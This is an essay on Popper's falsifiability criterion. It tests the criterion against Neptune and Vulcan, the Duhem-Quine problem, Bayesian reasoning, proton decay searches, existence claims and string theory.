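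*Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (Rüdiger, 2026) describes an attempt to test Einstein's prediction in 1914, when the astronomer Erwin Freundlich set out to photograph an eclipse in the Crimea. Before there was any result, Einstein wrote to a friend, "I no longer doubt the correctness of the whole system". He was then predicting only half of the deflection of starlight that astronomers later found, so a successful measurement would have contradicted his theory. But war broke out, the Russians interned Freundlich, and nobody took the photographs.

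Not all the results were favourable, even in 1919. Dyson and colleagues mentioned that an American astronomer, Charles St. John, had looked for the predicted reddening of sunlight and had not confirmed it. Einstein had written that general relativity would be untenable if this effect did not exist, which greatly impressed Popper. But physicists did not abandon the theory, though they had no unambiguous measurement of the effect until the 1960s. Popper can reply that one astronomer's failure to find a tiny effect is not a reproducible refutation. Norton's explanation is that a new theory needs someone to persevere with it when it is in difficulty, and no one is more likely to do so than the person who proposed it.

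Einstein could be as attached to his theory as Freud was to his, but he had little control over the tests. Anyone with a suitable telescope could check the deflection of starlight without asking him what the theory meant or whether a photograph supported it. Freundlich did so at an eclipse in Sumatra in 1929. He obtained a value 30 per cent above the prediction and announced that it was incompatible with the theory, although Einstein chaired the advisory board of the institute where Freundlich worked. A colleague, Hans Ludendorff, reworked the same data and got 1.90 arcseconds, much closer to the prediction. When Freud relied on material that only a trained analyst could interpret, outsiders had no comparable way to check his claims.

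## Neptune, Vulcan and the question of what a failed prediction refutes

Freundlich blamed Einstein's theory for the high figure he got in Sumatra, while Ludendorff blamed the way Freundlich had handled the data. Astronomers had faced a similar choice twice in the nineteenth century, when first Uranus and then Mercury strayed from the path Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that something unseen was pulling on the planet, which turned out to be true of Uranus but not of Mercury.

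### A planet beyond Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then searched old records and found at least seventeen earlier sightings by observers who had not recognised it as a planet. Alexis Bouvard could find no orbit that fitted both the old and the new positions, so he discarded the old ones for the tables of its motion he published in 1821. Even so, the tables missed some modern positions by as much as nine arcseconds. By 1832 Uranus was half an arcminute (thirty arcseconds) behind its predicted place, and by 1844 two arcminutes, as Bamford recounts in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (1989). By then astronomers could measure positions to within a few arcseconds.

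Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845. His recalculation of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn still left an error of more than forty arcseconds for that year. In June 1846 he showed that no elliptical orbit would fit the observations if only the known bodies were acting on Uranus. According to Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, he would consider changing the law of gravitation only after exhausting every other cause. A comet might have knocked Uranus into a new orbit around the time the planet was discovered, but no single ellipse fitted even the observations made since then. A moon heavy enough to have the effect would have been visible. A planet near Saturn would have disturbed Saturn too, and so would a very remote one, because it would have to be enormous to affect Uranus. That left a planet at a moderate distance beyond Uranus.

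Le Verrier published Neptune's predicted orbit on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on 23 September and found the planet that night, 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, when he saw a "star" that was missing from a good new chart. In England, John Couch Adams had independently made a similar calculation, but his predictions kept changing. Astronomers at Cambridge searched for six weeks without success, according to Sky & Telescope's *Secret Documents Rewrite the Discovery of Neptune*.

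Le Verrier's description of the planet was less accurate than his prediction of where to look. He had said that its average distance from the sun must be between 35.04 and 37.90 times the earth's, but Neptune's is about 30. Strictly speaking, the planet he described does not exist. Critics later held those limits against him, although Neptune did account for the motion of Uranus.

### A planet inside Mercury's orbit

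The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was much smaller. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from the earth. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 of these to the slow wobble of the earth's axis and about 532 to the pull of the other planets, chiefly Venus and Jupiter. The remaining 42.56, with an uncertainty of 0.94, is the excess that Einstein and Besso tried to account for in 1913. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 in 1859. Simon Newcomb obtained 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.

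Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter. He calculated that a planet halfway between Mercury and the sun would need about as much mass as Mercury, and he doubted that anyone could have missed such a planet during a total eclipse. He therefore preferred a swarm of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that he had watched a round black spot cross the sun on 26 March 1859. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an extract from a book by Thomas Levenson, describes how Le Verrier arrived unannounced on New Year's Eve, questioned the doctor for an hour and left convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit of just under twenty days. By February 1860 astronomers were calling the planet Vulcan.

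Lescarbault's object was far too small to explain Mercury's motion. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) puts the object's mass at a seventeenth of Mercury's, when 1.6 times Mercury's mass was needed. A planet that heavy might have been visible since antiquity.

Systematic searches also failed to find Vulcan again. Observers in Australia and India watched the sun on the dates predicted for the spring of 1860 and saw nothing. Benjamin Gould took 42 photographs of the eclipse of 1869 and found no planet in them. William Denning organised teams of amateurs to watch the sun for three springs in a row, and they did not find it either. The crossing Le Verrier predicted for early October 1876 did not happen, and he died the following September. Two experienced astronomers, Watson and Swift, announced that they had seen Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, but Koberlein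 notes in *planet that never was* that later observations did not agree with theirs.

Some astronomers tried changing the law instead. Newton's gravitational force weakens with the square of the distance, and Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 in place of 2 would give Mercury the extra motion. But Berche and Medina report that the same exponent spoiled the predictions for other planets. The anomaly remained unexplained until 1915, when general relativity accounted for it without any added matter.

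### Duhem and Quine

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained why a failed prediction leaves this choice open. Let *T* be Newton's theory. By itself *T* implies nothing about where Uranus will be tonight. To get a prediction *O*, an astronomer needs a set of auxiliary hypotheses *A*: the masses and orbits of the known planets, the way the atmosphere bends light, and the assumption that no other body has a noticeable effect. So the prediction comes from the two together:

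(T ∧ A) → O.

Suppose a theory *T* and auxiliary assumptions *A* together entail an observation *O*. If *O* is false, *modus tollens* gives ¬(T ∧ A), which is equivalent to ¬T ∨ ¬A. The theory or at least one of the auxiliaries is false, but logic alone cannot determine which. Since *A* is itself a long conjunction, any of many assumptions could be at fault. This difficulty is easy to miss in the black swan example because a law about the colour of swans needs hardly any auxiliaries.

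The argument above is about falsification, so Popper's reply to Duhem does not answer it. In a footnote to his chapter *Falsifiability*, Popper wrote that Duhem denied the possibility of crucial experiments because he thought of them as verifying a theory, while Popper claimed only that they could falsify one. Popper also assumed that the statements linking a theory to a prediction describe particular circumstances, which observers can check one at a time. Hilary Putnam replied in 1974 that some of these statements are general, as the encyclopedia entry *Karl Popper* explains. For example, no list of observations can establish that nothing else is pulling on Uranus, because the statement covers everything that might exist anywhere.

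W. V. Quine's holism extended Duhem's point beyond physics. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he included logic and mathematics among the beliefs we might revise after a failed test, and he held that we can keep any statement if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. This claim is stronger than Duhem's, whose argument shows only that the failure does not by itself refute *T*. As Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960, the argument does not show that some other set of auxiliaries would always let *T* imply what was observed. One can always invent a trivial replacement, but astronomers wanted one that also fitted everything else they knew, and for Mercury they searched for more than fifty years without finding it.

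Thomas Nickles's encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* reports another reply, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that scientists design experiments to test particular parts of a system. An experiment that tests a theory will rarely test its auxiliaries as well, but scientists can test those separately. When Galle looked through his telescope, he was testing the assumption that there was no planet in that part of the sky, and he did not need Newton's theory to see whether a point of light was on the chart. Galle did still rely on his chart and telescope, as Quine could answer, but nobody had any reason to doubt them.

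### Lakatos's misbehaving planet

Imre Lakatos illustrated the problem with an invented case in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. He suggests that an unknown second planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect, is disturbing the first. Three years later, a bigger telescope shows nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud doesn't find one. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Either he proposes another explanation or everyone forgets the matter. His colleagues would have celebrated success in any of these searches as a victory for Newton, but none of the failures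 counts against Newton's theory.

Lakatos concluded that the "most admired scientific theories simply fail to forbid any observable state of affairs", because they normally include a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. Newton's theory forbids a planet to be in a certain place only if no other influence is at work anywhere in the universe. Observing the planet there therefore contradicts the theory and the clause together, and the physicist can always keep the theory by changing the clause.

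Lakatos used the story to criticize what he called dogmatic falsificationism, the view that facts can conclusively disprove theories. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) had attributed this view to "Popper₀", an imaginary figure invented by Popper's critics, and Popper always denied holding it. The story still poses a problem for Popper's purely logical criterion of 1982. If Newton's theory taken alone forbids nothing observable, it has no potential falsifiers, so the criterion classifies one of the best theories in the history of science as unscientific.

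Popper can reply that the criterion applies to the whole system of theory and auxiliaries. Every version of the system in Lakatos's story is falsifiable, and each one fails its test. This reply works if a scientific theory has to contribute to the predictions of a falsifiable system. Without that requirement, "the Absolute is perfect" would seem to count as scientific once somebody added it to Newton's laws, even though adding it changes none of the system's predictions. Newton's laws meet the requirement because the system makes hardly any predictions without them. The requirement is weaker than demanding that a theory have potential falsifiers of its own.

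Lakatos also made his physicist's task easier by giving him only one anomalous orbit to explain. In Newton's theory a hidden mass pulls on everything near it, so a body that explains one anomaly will usually create others. Le Verrier used this reasoning to rule out a planet near Saturn. Newcomb and others later suggested that a ring of dust or asteroids might be disturbing Mercury. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* explains that such a ring would also have perturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that conflict with observation. Although Newton's theory doesn't rule out any single position of a planet, it limits how astronomers can explain the motions of all the planets together.

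### Before anyone had looked

Popper allowed scientists to add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the system more testable. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who defend a rival account of science based on probability, called the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc and pointed out that it was correct. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), a defence of Popper from Conjectures and Refutations, objects that they misstate his position. Popper discussed the case in 1974, in a passage that Bamford quotes. He said that astronomers' only reason for introducing the planet was ad hoc, but that the hypothesis was an acceptable auxiliary because it was independently testable. Anyone with a telescope could look for the new planet at its predicted position.

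The Vulcan hypothesis was also testable. A planet with the orbit that Le Verrier calculated would cross the face of the sun two to four times a year, and astronomers could also look for it during eclipses. Even his original proposal, a swarm of small bodies, was testable, because he expected some of them to be large enough to appear as moving spots on the sun. By Popper's rule, the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were both legitimate when Le Verrier proposed them, so the rule did not distinguish between them before the searches began. This is not a fault in the rule, because a rule for deciding which guesses are worth testing should not have to pick out the true ones in advance.

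Astronomers could, however, have noticed a difference between the two cases at the time. In 1846 they had almost no evidence that the space beyond Uranus was empty. Bamford found that nobody had planned a search for a planet there until 1845. Astronomers had been hunting for asteroids, but often in parts of the sky well away from the band in which the planets move. He therefore rejects Popper's description of the motion of Uranus as a "prima facie falsification" of Newton's law. The law had much evidence behind it, while the assumption that there were no more planets was only a convenience. In Vulcan's case, people had watched the sun and its eclipses for centuries, and Le Verrier himself thought that a planet of the required size should already have been found.

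This difference concerns how probable each hypothesis was, and Popper did not want scientists to choose theories by their probability. He also could not give much weight to the strongest argument for Vulcan, that the same method had just worked for Neptune. The German astronomer Johann Encke told Le Verrier that Neptune was the most outstanding conceivable proof of universal gravitation, according to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*. Expecting a second success because of the first is an inductive inference, and it was reasonable here even though it led astronomers to the wrong answer.

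Bamford adds that it can be sensible to test an assumption without believing it is false. Someone repairing an appliance may check the wiring first because the check is quick and reliable, even while suspecting another part. Looking for a planet was such a check. Those who wanted to change the law of gravitation also needed the search, since an undiscovered planet would have ruined their case.

Popper's rule is more useful for judging what happened after the searches failed. Gould concluded from his photographs that small inner planets could not be responsible for Mercury's motion. Yvon Villarceau replied that some arrangements of asteroids could pull on Mercury strongly enough and still escape detection. This comes close to an immunising move, because it explains why astronomers would not see what the original proposal had led them to look for. Even invisible matter near the sun could be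 tested, though, as its conflict with the orbits of Mercury and Venus shows. Le Verrier made a milder change of the same sort in 1876. When Vulcan failed to cross the sun, he proposed a steeper tilt for its orbit and warned that the next crossing might be five or more years away.

### Dividing the blame

If we assign a probability to each assumption, we can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how much a failed prediction should count against each one. Suppose that before the test the theory has a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6, and that the two are independent. Multiplying the probabilities for each case gives the third column of the table. Suppose also that the prediction cannot fail if both are true, and that it fails with the same probability *k* in each of the other three cases. The failure then rules out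 the first row. The other rows add up to 0.46, and *k* cancels out, so dividing each of them by 0.46 gives the last column.

| Theory | Auxiliary | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probability of the theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. Someone who began with these beliefs would be right to look for a new planet, and would not be protecting a favourite theory from the evidence.

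The result depends on the starting probabilities. If the auxiliary also starts at 0.9, which is perhaps closer to Mercury's case, both end at about 0.47. The example also assumes that the theory and the auxiliary are independent. This is plausible for a law of gravitation and the number of planets, but not for a theory and an instrument whose design relies on that theory.

The least realistic assumption is that the failure is equally likely in the last three rows. "The theory is false" covers every possible alternative to Newton, and in 1859 none of them led anyone to expect Mercury's extra motion, though general relativity later did. Suppose the theory and the auxiliary again start at 0.9 and 0.6, but the observed failure is twenty times as likely when the theory is false and the auxiliary true as in the other two cases. The theory's probability then drops to about 0.23 and the auxiliary's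 rises to 0.75. This fits Lakatos's 1968 remark that even if Mercury's perihelion refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory made us reject it. Popper would have objected to the whole exercise, but without some judgment of this kind it is hard to explain why astronomers were right to doubt their list of planets before they doubted Newton.

### Dark matter and modified gravity

Physicists still face Le Verrier's choice, now on the scale of galaxies. Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain dark matter, which neither gives off nor absorbs light. Berche and Medina compare this to adding an unknown planet. A minority follow Mordehai Milgrom, who proposed in 1983 that Newton's law needs changing where accelerations are extremely small.

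Neither side has yet been confirmed by a discovery like that of Neptune. The LUX-ZEPLIN team looks for flashes that dark matter particles might cause in ten tonnes of liquid xenon, deep in a former gold mine in South Dakota. In 2025 the team reported no sign of such particles in 280 days of observation. This rules out some kinds of particle, but theorists can propose others that interact more weakly, much as Villarceau proposed asteroids that Gould's camera would miss. Milgrom's law works well for single galaxies, but clusters of galaxies still have too little visible mass to fit it, so his supporters also have to add unseen matter.

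Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances offer a more direct test, because their accelerations are small enough for Milgrom's law to matter and dark matter should have almost no effect on them. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that such pairs move faster than Newton's law allows. Indranil Banik and colleagues, using data from the same satellite, found that the pairs move as Newton's law predicts. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the pairs are also being pulled by a third star that is too faint or too close to its neighbour to see.

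## Proton decay and claims about existence and chance

The LUX-ZEPLIN team ruled out some kinds of dark matter particle by watching a tank and finding no sign of them. Physicists have tested theories about the proton in the same way since the early 1980s. According to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, protons never decay. Grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of one force, imply that they occasionally do. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest of these theories, minimal SU(5), in 1974. It implied that protons last very roughly 10³¹ years on average.

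"No proton ever decays" is falsifiable, because a single decay would contradict it. "Some protons decay" rules out no observation, because however many protons physicists watch, another may decay elsewhere or later. Physicists tested and gave up the claim that protons decay with a mean life of 10³¹ years, although strictly speaking it rules out no observation either.

### The arithmetic of waiting

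The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so nobody can wait for a particular proton to decay. But a mean life of 10³¹ years gives each proton one chance in 10³¹ of decaying in any given year, and physicists can watch a great many protons at once. If they watch *n* protons for *t* years and the mean life is τ, they should expect

N = nt/τ

decays, provided that *t* is tiny compared with τ. The chance that none of the protons decays is e⁻ᴺ. About 3,000 tonnes of water contain 10³³ protons, and the table shows what to expect from watching them for one year.

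| Mean life in years | Expected decays | Chance of no decays |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10³² | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10³³ | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10³⁴ | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 10³⁵ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A year in which the tank records no decay is overwhelming evidence against a mean life of 10³¹ years but almost no evidence against one of 10³⁵ years. It also gives little support to the claim that protons are stable, because the tank would very probably have recorded no decay even if their mean life were only 10³⁵ years. Philosophers who write about severe testing base their account of evidence on the principle that a result supports a claim only if a different result would have been likely had the claim been false.

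Detectors also miss some decays. If a detector recognises 40 per cent of them, the expected number of observed decays in the first row falls from 100 to 40, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

### What the detectors found

In minimal SU(5) a proton usually decays into a positron and a neutral pion, which turns almost at once into two gamma rays. In a tank of water these particles produce faint rings of light, which sensors on the tank's walls can detect. One of the first large detectors, IMB, was in a salt mine beside Lake Erie. In 1983 its team reported that 3,300 tonnes of water had shown no such decay in 80 days, and that the proton's lifetime must be more than 6.5 × 10³¹ years.

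Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water a kilometre under a Japanese mountain, began taking data in 1996. Two years later, Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues raised the limit to 1.6 × 10³³ years in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues set the newest limit for this kind of decay in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020), using 22 years of data. Their exposure of 450 kiloton-years is equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons, for one year. They estimated that they would recognise about 40 per cent of decays in the main part of the tank and 26 per cent near its walls. They would miss some decays because an oxygen nucleus can absorb or deflect a pion produced inside it.

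After these losses, the search was equivalent to watching 5.6 × 10³⁴ protons for a year with a perfect detector. If the proton's mean life were 10³¹ years, the team should have seen about 5,600 decays, but they saw none. Neutrinos from the atmosphere sometimes produce events that look like a decay, and the team had expected 0.59 of these.

Takenaka and colleagues published a lower limit on the proton's lifetime of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, at 90 per cent confidence. If the lifetime were exactly that long, they would have seen 2.3 decays on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been e⁻²·³, or about one in ten. They used a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all decay rates as equally likely, but it gives the same limit here.

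Each limit covers only one way for a proton to decay. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) report the first search in Super-Kamiokande for decays into a positron and two neutral pions. They set a limit of 7.2 × 10³³ years, about fifty times the previous one. Another paper from the experiment, *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), covers decays into a charged antilepton and an invisible particle. Its limit is 1.72 × 10³³ years when the antilepton is a positron. Someone who claims that some protons decay can always propose another kind of decay or a longer proton lifetime.

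The same paper explains that the limits rule out minimal SU(5), but more elaborate theories, such as some based on a larger symmetry called SO(10), predict lifetimes beyond the present limits. Physicists therefore gave up the simplest theory and kept the idea of unification. That idea alone does not predict a lifetime, so it is closer to what Popper called a metaphysical research programme. Individual theories that do predict one are testable in principle, although testing some of them may require a larger tank than anyone can build.

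### Treating the improbable as forbidden

Minimal SU(5) did not strictly forbid Super-Kamiokande's result. The chance of seeing no decays when 5,600 are expected is extremely small, but not zero. A stubborn defender could accept every report from the experiment, keep the lifetime of 10³¹ years and put the result down to luck, without contradicting himself.

Popper saw this problem in 1934 and said it looked like a fatal blow to his ideas about method. A fair coin can produce a run of heads of any length, and over enough tosses we should expect it to. So no finite record of tosses contradicts the claim that a coin is fair, even though we soon stop believing the claim if every toss comes up heads. Probability statements therefore have no potential falsifiers.

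Popper also saw that unlimited appeals to chance could explain anything. Someone could claim that there is no law of gravity and that particles move at random. If the world lasts long enough, all the particles will almost certainly move as such a law would require for some long period, and we may be living in one. Popper called such speculation metaphysical and, to keep it out of science, proposed a rule against explaining reproducible effects as accumulations of accidents.

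The rule allows for improbable events. All the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather at one end, but a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could not tell whether the observation was a mistake. The rule applies to effects that others can reproduce. Detectors in two countries have run for decades without finding a proton decay, so blaming luck for the failure of minimal SU(5) breaks Popper's rule.

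Popper declined to say how improbable a result must be before we treat it as forbidden. He argued that with enough events the choice hardly affects the verdict, and the proton searches support this. If we reject any lifetime that gives less than a one in ten chance of seeing no decays, the 2020 data exclude lifetimes below 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. The limit drops to about 8 × 10³³ years if we use one in a thousand instead, and to about 4 × 10³³ years for one in a million. The last standard is a hundred thousand times stricter than the first but lowers the limit only by a factor of six, and all three standards exclude a lifetime of 10³¹ years.

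This resembles the significance thresholds that researchers use in statistics. With a threshold of 5 per cent, they reject a hypothesis if, were it true, results at least as far from its predictions would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Both rules treat something improbable as if it had been ruled out. But a researcher who tests many true hypotheses at 5 per cent will wrongly reject about one in twenty, and one significant result does not establish a reproducible effect. Popper was also thinking mainly of physical effects involving enormous numbers of events. His argument that the exact figure is unimportant fails for a study of forty people, where the choice between 5 per cent and 1 per cent can easily determine whether the hypothesis is rejected.

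Low probability cannot be the only test. If a coin is fair, every particular sequence of a thousand tosses has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, yet we do not conclude after every thousand tosses that the coin is biased. Popper's rule forbids only systematic deviations that people can predict and reproduce, such as too many heads. This is sensible, but it means that investigators have to decide which deviations count, preferably before they see the results.

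I think the rule works well for proton decay, but it creates a problem for Popper. He concluded that probability statements are metaphysical insofar as nothing can falsify them, and that scientists nevertheless use them as falsifiable statements. Whether a sentence about the proton's lifetime is scientific then depends on how people treat it. That is hard to reconcile with his 1982 statement that falsifiability is "a purely logical affair". If logic alone decides, a claim about the half-life of radium is not falsifiable, even though nobody would call it unscientific.

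### "There is at least one"

The difficulty with "some protons decay" is different. The statement gives no rate of decay, so it doesn't make a tank with no observed decays improbable, and a rule about small probabilities doesn't help. Popper accepted that bare existence claims such as "there are white ravens" are unfalsifiable, and he classified them as metaphysical.

Popper knew that physicists and chemists make claims that something exists. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it without success until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Those predictions were testable and led to the discovery, whereas the bare claim that the element existed had been little help in the search. In a later footnote Popper added that an existence claim can make a theory more testable when it is part of the theory, and that the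 whole system then counts as scientific. Minimal SU(5) fits this description, since it implied that protons decay and also how and how fast they do so.

Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, gives an example that is not tied to a theory, the claim that there is an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table. Nobody could search everywhere, so the claim is unfalsifiable. Norton thinks it was still a respectable idea, unlike the flat earth, until atomic physics gave good reasons to reject it. Popper need not disagree, since he thought metaphysical ideas could be respectable and useful. But he would have to say that chemists who wondered about such an element were not doing empirical science until they added something testable.

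His classification is harder to accept when a search succeeds. If Super-Kamiokande had recorded dozens of clear decays, physicists would have announced that protons decay, and they would have known this by observation. It seems perverse to call that claim metaphysical. Popper could reply that they would have refuted the law that protons never decay, and would next measure the decay rate. This is a fair description, but observation would still have established the existence claim. He admitted that observation can refute universal statements and verify existential ones, and that the difference in their status comes only from his criterion.

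One observation does not automatically verify an existence claim, just as it does not automatically refute a law. Takenaka and colleagues found one event that looked like a proton decaying into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and a pion. They did not announce a discovery, because they had expected neutrinos to produce 0.94 such events.

### Denials and consequences

In a 1950 essay reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, the philosopher Carl Hempel drew a more general objection from such cases. He was discussing falsifiability as a test of meaning, and he said in a note that he did not know whether Popper would accept his version of the criterion. Part of the objection is that a falsifiable statement can have an unfalsifiable denial, as with the swans. Popper could accept this, but it means that when two people disagree about whether protons ever decay, only the claim that they never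 do counts as scientific. This is awkward if we are classifying their beliefs, but not if we are asking which of them has said what observation would prove him wrong.

A falsifiable statement can also have unfalsifiable consequences. Norton's example is the statement "Vulcan, with a certain mass and orbit, explains the motion of Mercury," which was falsifiable and which astronomers falsified. The statement implies that there is some way for Newton's theory to explain the motion of Mercury. Nobody can falsify that claim, because there may always be another way that nobody has tried. Norton worries that in a complicated investigation a scientist could move from a falsifiable claim to an unfalsifiable one by a simple inference without noticing.

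I don't find this part of the objection strong. Every statement implies some statements that say less. For example, "it will rain here tomorrow" implies "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Any criterion that keeps empty statements out of science must therefore exclude some consequences of scientific statements. Popper made much the same point about statements that say very little.

Hempel also pointed to statements that combine "all" and "some", such as "for every substance there is a solvent". To refute this one, someone would have to show that nothing anywhere dissolves a given substance. Popper replied that such statements are unfalsifiable only when the search has no limit. "Every proton decays at some time" is unfalsifiable, because any surviving proton may decay later. "Every proton decays within a hundred years" has the same form, but it is falsifiable and false. Popper's reply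 is correct, but it leaves claims with no such limit outside science, and Hempel thought some of them were integral to scientific theories.

### The perfect absolute

Hempel's remaining objection is the tacking problem, which is that a falsifiable theory stays falsifiable when someone adds an untestable claim to it. If "the absolute is perfect" is added to Newton's laws, any report that contradicts the laws also contradicts the longer theory. Popper wanted to drop such additions, and in 1934 he asked that a theory's axioms include no superfluous assumptions.

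One way to apply this advice is the requirement, already needed to answer Lakatos, that each part of a theory help to produce its predictions. But suppose someone adds "the absolute is perfect" to minimal SU(5) and writes the result as two axioms:

1. The absolute is perfect.
2. If the absolute is perfect, then minimal SU(5) is true.

Together, these two axioms are logically equivalent to minimal SU(5) with the idle clause added. But neither axiom yields any predictions without the other, so the perfection of the absolute now seems to be needed to derive the predictions. So whether a part of a theory is idle depends on how we divide the theory into parts.

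A similar trick works against A. J. Ayer's test of meaning. Ayer proposed that a statement has empirical import if, together with other hypotheses, it implies an observation that those hypotheses do not imply alone. But "the absolute is perfect" passes if we add the hypothesis "if the absolute is perfect, this apple is red". Ayer then restricted which hypotheses could be used. The logician Alonzo Church showed that, given three observation statements of which none implies another, the new version still admitted every statement or its denial. Hempel decided that it was useless to keep looking for such a test.

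A better reply is to compare whole theories, although the resulting rule excludes too much. Minimal SU(5) is weaker than minimal SU(5) with the absolute added, but the same observations count against both. We could then say that the stronger theory contains something idle, however anyone writes its axioms. But for any theory about quarks there is also a weaker theory, which is just the claim that everything observable happens as if the quark theory were true. The two make the same predictions, so by this rule the quarks are idle too.

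Hempel's own solution was to admit only statements translatable into a language built from terms for observable things, which has no place for "the absolute". He had to loosen the rules to admit even temperature, and doubted that the looser rules would cover electric fields. Physicists have good reasons to keep quarks and drop the absolute, because they use quarks to derive many different predictions, while the absolute appears only in a conditional invented to give it a use. But this is a judgment about how useful an idea is across a whole theory, and they cannot make it using the logical criterion.

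## String theory and tests that are out of reach

The grand unified theories that physicists tested by watching for proton decay leave out gravity. String theory includes it, but nobody has found an experiment that could rule out string theory the way Super-Kamiokande ruled out minimal SU(5). Physics departments have still employed string theorists since the 1980s. If the theory is untestable, as critics say, then either falsifiability is not necessary for science or string theory is not science.

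### Strings and the landscape

String theory replaces the point particles of established physics with tiny vibrating loops, whose different vibrations appear to us as different particles. One of these particles would carry gravity, which is a large part of the theory's appeal. When physicists apply the usual rules of quantum theory to Einstein's account of gravity, they get infinite answers, because the force grows too strong at very short distances. Polchinski (2015), in *String theory to the rescue*, compares this to an older problem with the weak nuclear force, which theorists solved by predicting new particles that experimenters later found. Adding a few particles was not enough for gravity, and replacing points with strings was the first thing that worked.

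The strings are probably far too small to detect. The speed of light *c*, the strength of gravity *G* and the quantum constant ħ combine to give a length,

√(ħG/c³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm,

known as the Planck length, and this is the natural first guess for the size of a string. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁷ cm, which is sixteen powers of ten too large. John Schwarz, one of the theory's founders, noted in *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* (2008) that strings might be bigger than this guess, so experimenters had reason to look for them at the LHC, but he "would be astonished" if they turned up. They have not.

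The theory also requires ten dimensions, nine of space and one of time. String theorists suppose that six of the space dimensions are curled up too tightly for us to notice. The particles and forces we observe depend on how these six are curled up, and the equations allow a huge number of arrangements. Physicists often cite the figure 10⁵⁰⁰, and they call this set of solutions the landscape.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in his book *Not Even Wrong* (2006) that so many solutions probably destroy any hope of prediction. In a passage that *Data vs theory* quotes, he says that even after we discard every solution that disagrees with existing data, enough will remain to give almost any result for the next experiment. A rough calculation shows why. If the solutions are spread evenly over the possible values of nature's constants, and physicists have measured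 those constants to 200 digits in all, only one solution in 10²⁰⁰ fits the data, but that still leaves 10³⁰⁰. The argument is weaker if the spread is uneven. If no solution has some property, the theory forbids that property, and some string theorists are looking for such gaps.

Having many solutions is not itself a fault. Newton's theory allows many comet orbits, and astronomers can predict a comet's path once they know which orbit it follows. String theorists could likewise make predictions if they knew which solution describes our universe, but they don't. Polchinski admits that nobody yet knows the full form of string theory's equations.

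### Three complaints

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk brought the dispute to a wide audience in *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), where they appealed to Popper and wanted only testable theories to receive the "imprimatur of science". Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* pointed out that this standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous forty years. But "untestable" can mean that no conceivable observation would contradict a theory, that nobody can make the observations that would contradict it, or that its supporters change it whenever an observation goes against it.

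Some conceivable observations could probably contradict string theory. In an accelerator that reached the Planck scale, colliding strings should produce a long series of ever heavier particles, and finding none would count against the theory. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguishes tests that we can imagine but could never carry out from tests that the laws of physics allow but that are hopelessly impractical. His example of an impractical test is an accelerator the size of the galaxy. Popper's 1982 wording made falsifiability purely logical, so by that standard even an impractical test is enough to make a theory scientific. Ellis and Silk themselves accept that experiments could in principle test some aspects of string theory.

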